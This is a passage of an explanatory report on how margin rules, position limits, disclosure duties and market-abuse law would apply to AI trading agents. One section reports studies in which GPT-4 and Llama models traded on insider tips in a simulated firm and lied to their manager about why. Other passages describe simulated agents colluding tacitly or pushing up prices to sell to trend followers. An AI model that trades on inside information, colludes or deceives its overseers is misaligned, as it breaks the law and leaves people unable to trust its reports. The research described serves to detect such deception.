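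Such a crowd could move prices sharply, but would not have the same power as one trader. To corner the corn market, the agents would all have to refuse to sell until the price was high enough, but each owner would gain by selling slightly earlier than the others. Their profits would also go to 150,000 different people. A single agent that secretly controlled accounts in many names would be far more dangerous, and whoever was behind it would be breaking the rule. Catching them depends on knowing who is behind each account. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that prediction markets will have to collect more of this information from January 2027.

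### How margin limits leverage

Margin is the money a trader must put up herself to support a position. She needs the initial margin to open it and must keep at least the maintenance margin while she holds it. If her own money falls below that level, she gets a margin call.

For most US shares, a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation T sets the initial margin at 50 per cent, so a customer with $100 can buy $200 of shares. FINRA sets the maintenance margin at 25 per cent of the shares' current value, although brokers can require more. If the shares fall by a third to about $133, the customer still owes $100 and has about $33 of her own left. That is 25 per cent of the shares' value, so any further fall leads to a margin call.

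Futures work differently because the buyer does not borrow the price of the goods. The exchange's clearing house sets a deposit that should cover nearly all one-day price moves, and collects losses every day. Brokers may ask their customers for more. The deposit is often a small percentage of the contract's value, so leverage can be high. These are typical maximums, with an assumed 5 per cent deposit for corn:

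| Market | Trader's own money | Maximum leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi event contracts | 100% | 1 |
| US shares, ordinary margin account | 50% | 2 |
| US shares, account with risk-based margin | about 15% | about 7 |
| Corn futures | 5% | 20 |
| Some offshore crypto exchanges | 1–2% | 50–100 |

Large customers can get risk-based margin, which depends on how much a whole portfolio would lose in a bad market. This is one way a hedge fund can reach leverage of four or more. By contrast, traders usually pay for event contracts in full. The CFTC asks in its notice whether prediction markets should be able to offer margin, according to PolicyRisk's *CFTC Seeks Ideas on Regulating Bets in Prediction Markets Nationwide* (2026). Margin would speed up both a good forecaster's gains and a bad one's losses.

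Margin rules apply to an AI agent as firmly as to a person. The lender or exchange has a strong reason to enforce them because its own money is at risk, and it usually has the right to sell a customer's positions without asking. On decentralised crypto exchanges, software does this automatically without knowing who the trader is, so margin is the only one of these limits that an anonymous agent would also face.

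The effect of the Regulation T limit on growth depends on the strategy. Brown's imaginary fund of AI stocks grew fastest with a leverage of 1.6, which is below the limit of two, so the rule would not have slowed it. The trader who made ten unrelated bets a day needed a leverage of 200 to turn $10,000 into $1 billion in 11 months. With a leverage of two, her capital would grow by about 25 per cent a year above the return on cash, and reaching $1 billion would take about 46 years. With a leverage of seven, it would take about 13 years.

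FINRA used to require $25,000 in the margin account of anyone who regularly bought and sold the same shares within a day. On 4 June 2026, it replaced this with a requirement to hold enough money to cover the risk taken at each point in the day. Brokers have until 20 October 2027 to phase in the change, according to CE Council's *Firm Element Focus*. The new rule allows an agent with $5,000 to trade several times a day in an ordinary margin account, which the old rule prevented.

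### A large bet on corn

Suppose a company's agent manages $200 million and forecasts that corn will rise 3 per cent, from $4.00 to $4.12 a bushel. Each contract covers 5,000 bushels, so it is worth $20,000 at the current price. The agent plans to buy 100,000 contracts, worth $2 billion, which would earn $60 million if the forecast is right.

The agent can afford the deposit, which at $1,000 a contract comes to $100 million, half of what it has. The broker might refuse to let one customer take so much risk, but suppose it agrees. The exchange rejects any single order above its maximum size, so the agent splits the purchase into smaller orders.

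The agent has to stop at 57,800 contracts, the federal limit. It would then control 289 million bushels worth $1.16 billion and make about $35 million instead of $60 million. A second account with another broker would not help, because the CFTC counts both accounts toward the same limit. As delivery approaches, the agent also has to cut its holding in the expiring contract to 1,200, worth $24 million. It can sell the rest or move to contracts that expire later.

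The agent can then look for similar forecasts in other markets. Each has its own limit:

| Contract | Assumed price per bushel | Limit outside the spot month | Value at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | $4 | 57,800 contracts | $1.16 billion |
| Soybeans | $10 | 27,300 contracts | $1.37 billion |
| Chicago wheat | $5 | 19,300 contracts | $0.48 billion |
| Total | | | $3.0 billion |

If all three prices rise by 3 per cent, the agent makes about $90 million, more than two and a half times what it could make from corn alone. But at that size its leverage would be 15, so a fall of less than 7 per cent in all three markets would cost it the entire $200 million. With a leverage of two, it would hold only $400 million of contracts, about a third of the limit for corn alone. So an agent that manages its risk sensibly will reach position limits only once it is very rich.

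Suppose an agent has reached $1.5 billion and, at a leverage of two, holds the maximum in all three contracts, worth $3 billion in total. If it gains an average of 3 per cent a year on them, it makes $90 million a year, and the limits prevent that sum from growing while prices stay the same. But these rules don't stop it from investing the profits elsewhere, such as in an index fund. At a return of 7 per cent a year, the reinvested profits would be worth about $1.2 billion after ten years. The agent would then manage $2.7 billion, but its corn position would still be limited to 57,800 contracts.

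## Disclosure, surveillance and market-abuse law

An agent managing $2.7 billion would be hard to overlook. US brokers report every share order to a central database, the account's owner must report large trades and holdings, and regulators can freeze the account if they suspect insider trading or manipulation. But these rules are harder to apply when software makes the decisions, because the reports name an owner or manager and many offences depend on what a person knew or intended.

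### Reports on a growing account

A very active agent would probably have to report its trading before it had to report its holdings. The SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) introduced Rule 13h-1, which applies to anyone who trades 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, counting both purchases and sales. A large trader has to register with the SEC on a confidential form and gets an identification number, which its brokers attach to its trades. Schwab's client guide, *The Large Trader Rule*, gives the same thresholds.

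Anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed US company's voting shares must disclose it publicly. An investor who may want to influence the company files a Schedule 13D within five business days, a deadline the SEC shortened from ten calendar days in 2024. Passive investors can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, and some have until 45 days after the end of the quarter. In February 2025 the SEC's staff took a stricter view of who counts as passive. If an agent emailed a company's directors and threatened to vote against them, its owner might lose the right to use the shorter form.

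Investment managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares and similar securities publish their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. The SEC kept that threshold when it sought to renew the form in September 2025, according to PRIA's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025). The form leaves out short positions, futures and crypto tokens. A company that trades its own money has to file, but a person who trades only their own money does not, regardless of the amount.

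In the European Union, a trader who is short 0.1 per cent of a company's shares must tell the national regulator by the next trading day, and at 0.5 per cent must publish the position under her own name. The SEC adopted a rule in 2023 requiring monthly reports of large short positions, but has postponed it until 2028.

Suppose a company lets an agent trade its money without borrowing. The reports it would owe depend on its size:

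| Report | $1 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-trader registration | If it buys and sells everything ten times in a day or 100 times in a month | If it replaces a tenth of its portfolio in a day or all of it in a month | Almost certainly |
| Stake above 5% | Only in companies worth less than $20 million | Only in companies worth less than $2 billion | Only in companies worth less than $200 billion |
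| Quarterly holdings | No | If it holds only US shares | If at least 1% is in US shares |
| Public EU short position | Only in companies worth up to $200 million | Only in companies worth up to $20 billion | Only in companies worth up to $2 trillion |

An agent with $1 million that replaced its whole portfolio every day would trade about $42 million a month and would not have to file any of these reports, unless it put nearly everything into one tiny company. At $100 million it would probably have to register as a large trader, but the public might learn nothing for a long time. For example, a company that first reaches the Form 13F threshold in February 2027 does not have to file until February 2028.

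Even at $10 billion, outsiders would see only part of the portfolio. Futures brokers report any customer with at least 250 corn contracts, worth $5 million in the earlier example, to the CFTC, but the CFTC publishes only totals for groups of traders. Hedge fund advisers use Form PF to give regulators confidential details of their funds' borrowing. In April 2026 the SEC proposed raising the threshold for filing the form from $150 million to $1 billion, and the threshold for the more detailed reports from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. A company that trades only its own money advises no fund, so it would not file Form PF at any size.

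### A name for the owner and a code for the customer

The large-trader rule applies to a person who "exercises investment discretion" over an account, directly or through others she controls. Bloomberg Law's *New Rule 13h-1* explains that "person" includes individuals, companies and governments. Software is none of these, so the agent's owner or manager has to register. Public reports such as Form 13F likewise show which company holds the shares, but not whether an analyst or an AI agent chose them.

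The Consolidated Audit Trail, the central US database, records each order in US shares and listed options from the moment a broker receives it until it trades or lapses, and links it to a customer code. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to send the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. An investigator can still follow one customer's orders across several brokers, but has to ask a broker for the customer's name. The database does not cover futures or cryptocurrency tokens, and an investigator has no broker to ask for the name behind a self-custody wallet.

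Some regulators do identify the software. European investment firms' reports to regulators include a code identifying the algorithm that made an investment decision. In India, rules that took full effect in April 2026 require a tag on orders from retail customers' algorithms. After a sudden price drop, a regulator could use such codes to find every order one program sent. But two firms' agents may have different codes even if both run the same language model, so the codes would not show how many traders depended on that model.

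### How disclosure wears away an edge

Once other traders know about a position, they can copy it or trade against it. In 2026 the SEC proposed publishing mutual funds' holdings quarterly instead of monthly, partly because outsiders can use the information in ways that harm a fund's shareholders.

Suppose an agent expects shares in a $1 billion company to rise by 10 per cent and plans to buy 9 per cent of the company. It buys 5 per cent for $50 million, then slightly more, and its owner has to disclose the stake. If the news lifts the price by 7 per cent, the agent can expect a further rise of less than 3 per cent. It would have made about $4 million on the other $40 million it planned to invest, but can now expect only about $1.1 million. The shares it already owns have gained value, though it may have trouble selling so many at the new price.

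A short seller has more to fear from disclosure. If other traders know that she must eventually buy back 2 million shares, they can buy first and make her pay more.

Fast traders lose much less from disclosure, because their positions have usually changed by the time anyone sees them. Situational Awareness sold most of its shares on 30 July 2026, two weeks before a report on its end-of-June holdings would have been due. Quarterly disclosure therefore does little to slow an agent that holds shares for a day, but it could seriously slow one that builds large positions over months.

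### When an agent reads confidential mail

US courts call information material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to trade. It is non-public until it has reached investors generally. Trading on material non-public information is illegal if it breaches a duty, such as a director's duty to shareholders or a lawyer's duty to a client. Someone who trades on a tip can also be liable if she knows, or should know, that the tip breached a duty. EU law is broader because it does not require a breach of duty, though the information must be precise and likely to have a significant effect on the price.

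An agent that only collects public facts is usually legally safe, even if its conclusion is valuable and nobody else has reached it. The danger comes from giving one agent access to both confidential documents and a trading account. Suppose a lawyer lets an agent manage her mail and her investments. A client emails her a draft agreement to sell a company for $30 a share, and the agent buys 1,000 shares at $20.15. When the deal becomes public, the price rises to $29, giving her a profit of $8,850.

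If the lawyer knew about the deal and told the agent to buy, this is ordinary insider trading. If she had not opened the email and did not know about the purchase, a US regulator would struggle to prove that she meant to deceive anyone, though it might argue that she was reckless to connect the two accounts. Her ignorance may help her less in India, where the Supreme Court ruled in August 2026 that trading while possessing inside information is enough to presume insider trading (Mittal, 2026, *Insider Trading Presumed When Person Having Confidential Information Trades*). Whether the trade made money is irrelevant. That case concerned the chairman and promoters of a jewellery company (King Stubb & Kasiva, 2026, *Supreme Court Holds Possession of UPSI Coupled with Trading Presumes Insider Trading*), so it did not settle what "possession" means when only software has read the document.

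The agent could also break the law by trading the securities of companies other than the client. In 2024 a US jury found a biotechnology executive liable for buying options in a competitor after he learned that his own employer was about to be sold. A capable language model is good at working out which other companies will benefit from a secret deal.

Companies have long dealt with this by separating the staff who hold secrets from the staff who trade. US rules give a firm a defence if the person who made the trade did not know the secret and the firm had reasonable procedures to keep it from them. The defence was written for human traders, but the same separation works for agents. One agent can read the mail and another can trade, with no shared memory.

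### A simulated trader that acted on a tip

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on insider trading by AI. GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio for an invented firm, and a manager had told it that insider trading was illegal. The firm was doing badly, the manager demanded better results, and the model's search for good trades failed. A colleague then told it about an unannounced merger.

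GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs. When it did, it usually hid the reason from its manager, typically by attributing the purchase to market trends, and it tended to repeat the lie when asked directly. Less pressure and clearer prohibitions made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reused the scenario with a newer open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, which also gave deceptive explanations for its trades. They trained a simple classifier to recognise dishonesty from the model's internal activity. Across their tests, it caught at least 95 per cent of deceptive answers when set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless conversations. A compliance department could use such a detector on a model it runs itself, but not on one it can reach only through a developer's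 website.

These models are old by late 2026 standards, and the researchers built the scenario to tempt them, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current agent would trade on a tip. They still matter for surveillance. An agent's written reasons can help an investigator, but a firm that uses them as its only check may miss trades made on inside tips.

### Insiders in prediction markets

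Many more kinds of secret are valuable in prediction markets, because a contract may depend on a military operation or the contents of a video. In February 2026, Israeli prosecutors charged an army reservist and a civilian over Polymarket bets on military operations. In April, US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to make more than $400,000 on Polymarket from bets of about $33,000.

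Kalshi announced two smaller cases that month. It fined and suspended one of the YouTube star MrBeast's editors, who had bet about $4,000 on contracts about the channel. It also gave a candidate for governor of California a five-year ban after he bet about $200 on his own race. The exchange could act quickly because it knew its customers' names. Polymarket's main exchange identifies traders only by their wallets, but its trades are on a public blockchain, so investigators can follow the money until it reaches a business that checks identities.

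The CFTC's ban on fraud covers trading event contracts using information taken in breach of a duty. An agent working inside a company could break it by betting on the date of a product launch. One such bet might not earn much with a $25,000 accountability level, but an agent that reads every document in a large company might find hundreds of them.

### When the law asks what a trader intended

Insider trading concerns what a trader knows. Manipulation concerns what her trades do to the price, and the law differs on whether she must have meant to do it:

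| Law | What authorities generally have to prove |
|---|---|
| US securities fraud | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| US manipulation of share prices by trading | A purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
| US manipulation of futures prices | Specific intent to create an artificial price |
| US spoofing in futures | Intent to cancel an order when placing it |
| EU market abuse, civil penalties | That trades gave or were likely to give a false signal, or fixed an artificial price |
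| EU market abuse, criminal penalties | Intent |
| US and EU cartels | An agreement or, in the EU, other deliberate coordination |

The simulated planning programs pushed up a share's price and sold to trend followers. If a program did this in a real market, an EU regulator could fine its owner for the effect on the price alone, unless the owner showed a legitimate reason for the trades and they followed an accepted market practice. A US regulator would have to connect the scheme to a person's state of mind, which would be easier if the owner had seen the program do this in testing and used it anyway.

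Programs that learn to hold back their orders are harder to bring under the law in either place, because they have made no agreement and competitors are generally allowed to adapt to one another's behaviour. Goldstein explains that regulators look for communication or intent because people find it hard to sustain collusion without them. His simulated traders colluded without either, so he argues that the approach may need to change, but he does not propose a specific replacement.

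Judging traders by effects alone would also catch honest ones, because every large order moves the price. An honest order based on good research makes the price more accurate. The EU's defence for legitimate trading covers some of these cases, but traders have to prove that their trading was legitimate.

A sign of collusion is that traders buy or sell less than they would if they were competing. The researchers could measure this because they had built the market and knew what competing traders would do. A regulator would need to know what information each firm had and how much noise trading there was. Some of the programs also traded too little because of a learning error, which a fine for collusion would not correct.

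Requiring firms to test the programs before using them seems more practical. A regulator could make firms check, as Tran and Yu did, whether a program retaliates when a rival cheats, and keep the results. If a firm found retaliation and used the program anyway, a court could at least judge a person's decision. But a test would miss strategies that a program learned only after it started trading in the real market.

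### India's order against Jane Street

The largest recent manipulation case against an algorithmic trader shows how a regulator can infer intent from trades. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred four Jane Street companies from Indian markets and ordered them to hand over 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million). The firm had made $4.3 billion there in a little over two years, according to Fortune (2025).

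*SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), reproduced by the National Stock Exchange of India, concerns options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. On 17 January 2024, about 1.6 million people and firms traded these options, and their turnover, adjusted for the options' exposure to the index, was 353 times the turnover in the shares. A trader who moved prices in the relatively small share market could therefore affect prices in the much larger options market.

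SEBI alleges that Jane Street did this on 15 days when options were about to expire. On the morning of 17 January, it bought about $525 million of the banks' shares and futures on them, accounting for 15 to 25 per cent of trading in most of them. The index rose by about 600 points, or 1.3 per cent, in the first eight minutes. Over the morning, the firm also used options to build up a bet of about $3.9 billion that the index would fall. It then sold nearly all the shares and futures, the index fell, and the firm made about $88 million on the options.

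The difference in size is central to the allegation. Suppose a trader holds $1 million of shares and options equivalent to a $7.3 million bet against them, the same ratio as Jane Street's positions. If selling the shares helps push the index down by 1 per cent, the trader loses $10,000 on the shares and gains $73,000 on the options. Over the 18 days that SEBI examined in detail, Jane Street made 44.7 billion rupees on the options and lost 2 billion on shares and futures. On three of those days, SEBI says, the firm used a different method, trading heavily near the close to move its options' settlement price.

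SEBI concluded that manipulation was the only reasonable explanation from the size of the trades, their repeated reversal and the losses on the shares, without a message in which anyone admitted to a plan. One of the rules it cites requires a trader to have acted "knowingly", while another covers any act that amounts to manipulating a price. The order also says that the firm's trading systems "were clearly designed" to reverse the morning's purchases. The inference of deliberate design would be weaker against the owner of an agent that had found the strategy by itself, at least until someone warned the owner. Jane Street received a warning in February 2025, and SEBI alleges that it manipulated another index in May.

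Business Standard reports that Jane Street called its trading "basic index arbitrage" in a letter to staff. *More than arb*, an article on the trade website Risk.net, reports that at the start of trading on 17 January, options prices implied an index more than 500 points, or 110 basis points, above the value of the shares. Buying the shares while betting against the index through options was a natural way to arbitrage this gap, and selling the shares later would close the trade. A loss on one side of an arbitrage is normal, so the losses on shares are weaker evidence than SEBI suggests.

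Arbitrage alone does not explain why the options bet was more than seven times as large as the purchases. A source cited in the Risk.net article said the firm was running several strategies in parallel, so a separate bet on a falling index could account for the difference. Even then, the firm would have known that its own sales might help that bet. In *Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims*, market makers tended to side with SEBI and bankers with Jane Street, while most people wanted more facts.

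The firm's lawyer has since also argued before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that the shares had risen when Jane Street sold them (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*). The firm also says that two earlier surveillance reports, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's own staff, found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Those reports covered trading up to April 2024, which includes 12 of the 18 days, among them 17 January. This is a serious point in the firm's favour, unless SEBI's later analysis used better data or methods.

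Jane Street put the money in escrow, and the trading ban then lapsed under SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). By October 2026, Jane Street had still not resumed trading in India. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026) reports that the firm's appeal concerns access to documents and does not challenge the order. SEBI told the tribunal that it was still investigating and had not issued formal charges. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October (Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026)).

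A regulator can therefore take a large sum from a powerful trader long before it proves its case. But the sum was only about 1.4 per cent of Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue, and the firm kept trading elsewhere. SEBI also needed some luck, since it began looking after press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused former employees of taking a secret Indian strategy. It first linked the firm's accounts through their shared email domain. An agent using unconnected accounts might leave no such clues.

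Smaller traders also attract regulators' attention. In September 2026, SEBI acted against two related Indian firms that it accused of moving futures prices to profit from options on less heavily traded shares (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026).

### Who answers for an agent's trade

Suppose a customer tells an agent to make as much money as it can. The agent places large orders that it plans to cancel and makes $5,000 when other traders react to them. The customer did not know the agent would use this method.

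She is still the first person a regulator would approach, because she owns the account and the profit. US law generally treats a contract made by a person's software as that person's own, so she must pay for a bad trade even if the agent chose it. She may have to give up the $5,000, but punishing her for spoofing is harder without evidence that she intended it or ignored warnings.

The broker has to watch for suspicious trading, and could face a penalty if its systems flagged the cancelled orders and nobody acted. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not regard hosting agents as giving financial advice and compares an agent's suggestions to those a customer might get from the internet or a friend. The comparison fits suggestions better than orders, since a friend does not usually place trades in the customer's account.

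A developer that sells an agent as a way to manage people's investments may be an investment adviser, with a legal duty to act in its customers' interests. It has fewer duties if it sells a general tool instead. In India, a provider's duties depend partly on whether customers can know the algorithm's logic. If they cannot, the provider must register with SEBI as a research analyst.

The company that trained the underlying model is the least involved in the trade. It usually does not know what the customer asked for, and its contract typically limits what the customer can claim. To hold the company responsible for assisting a fraud, the SEC would have to show that it knew about the fraud or was reckless. The EU's new product liability law covers software released from 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so a customer whose agent only loses money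 cannot use it.

A court may still find someone or something to hold liable even if nobody admits to owning an agent. In 2023 a US federal court ruled that Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who ran trading software on a blockchain, counted as a "person" under futures law. It ordered the group to pay $643,542 after nobody appeared to defend it. A court could similarly fine a company run by an agent, but it could not collect from a wallet that only the agent could open.
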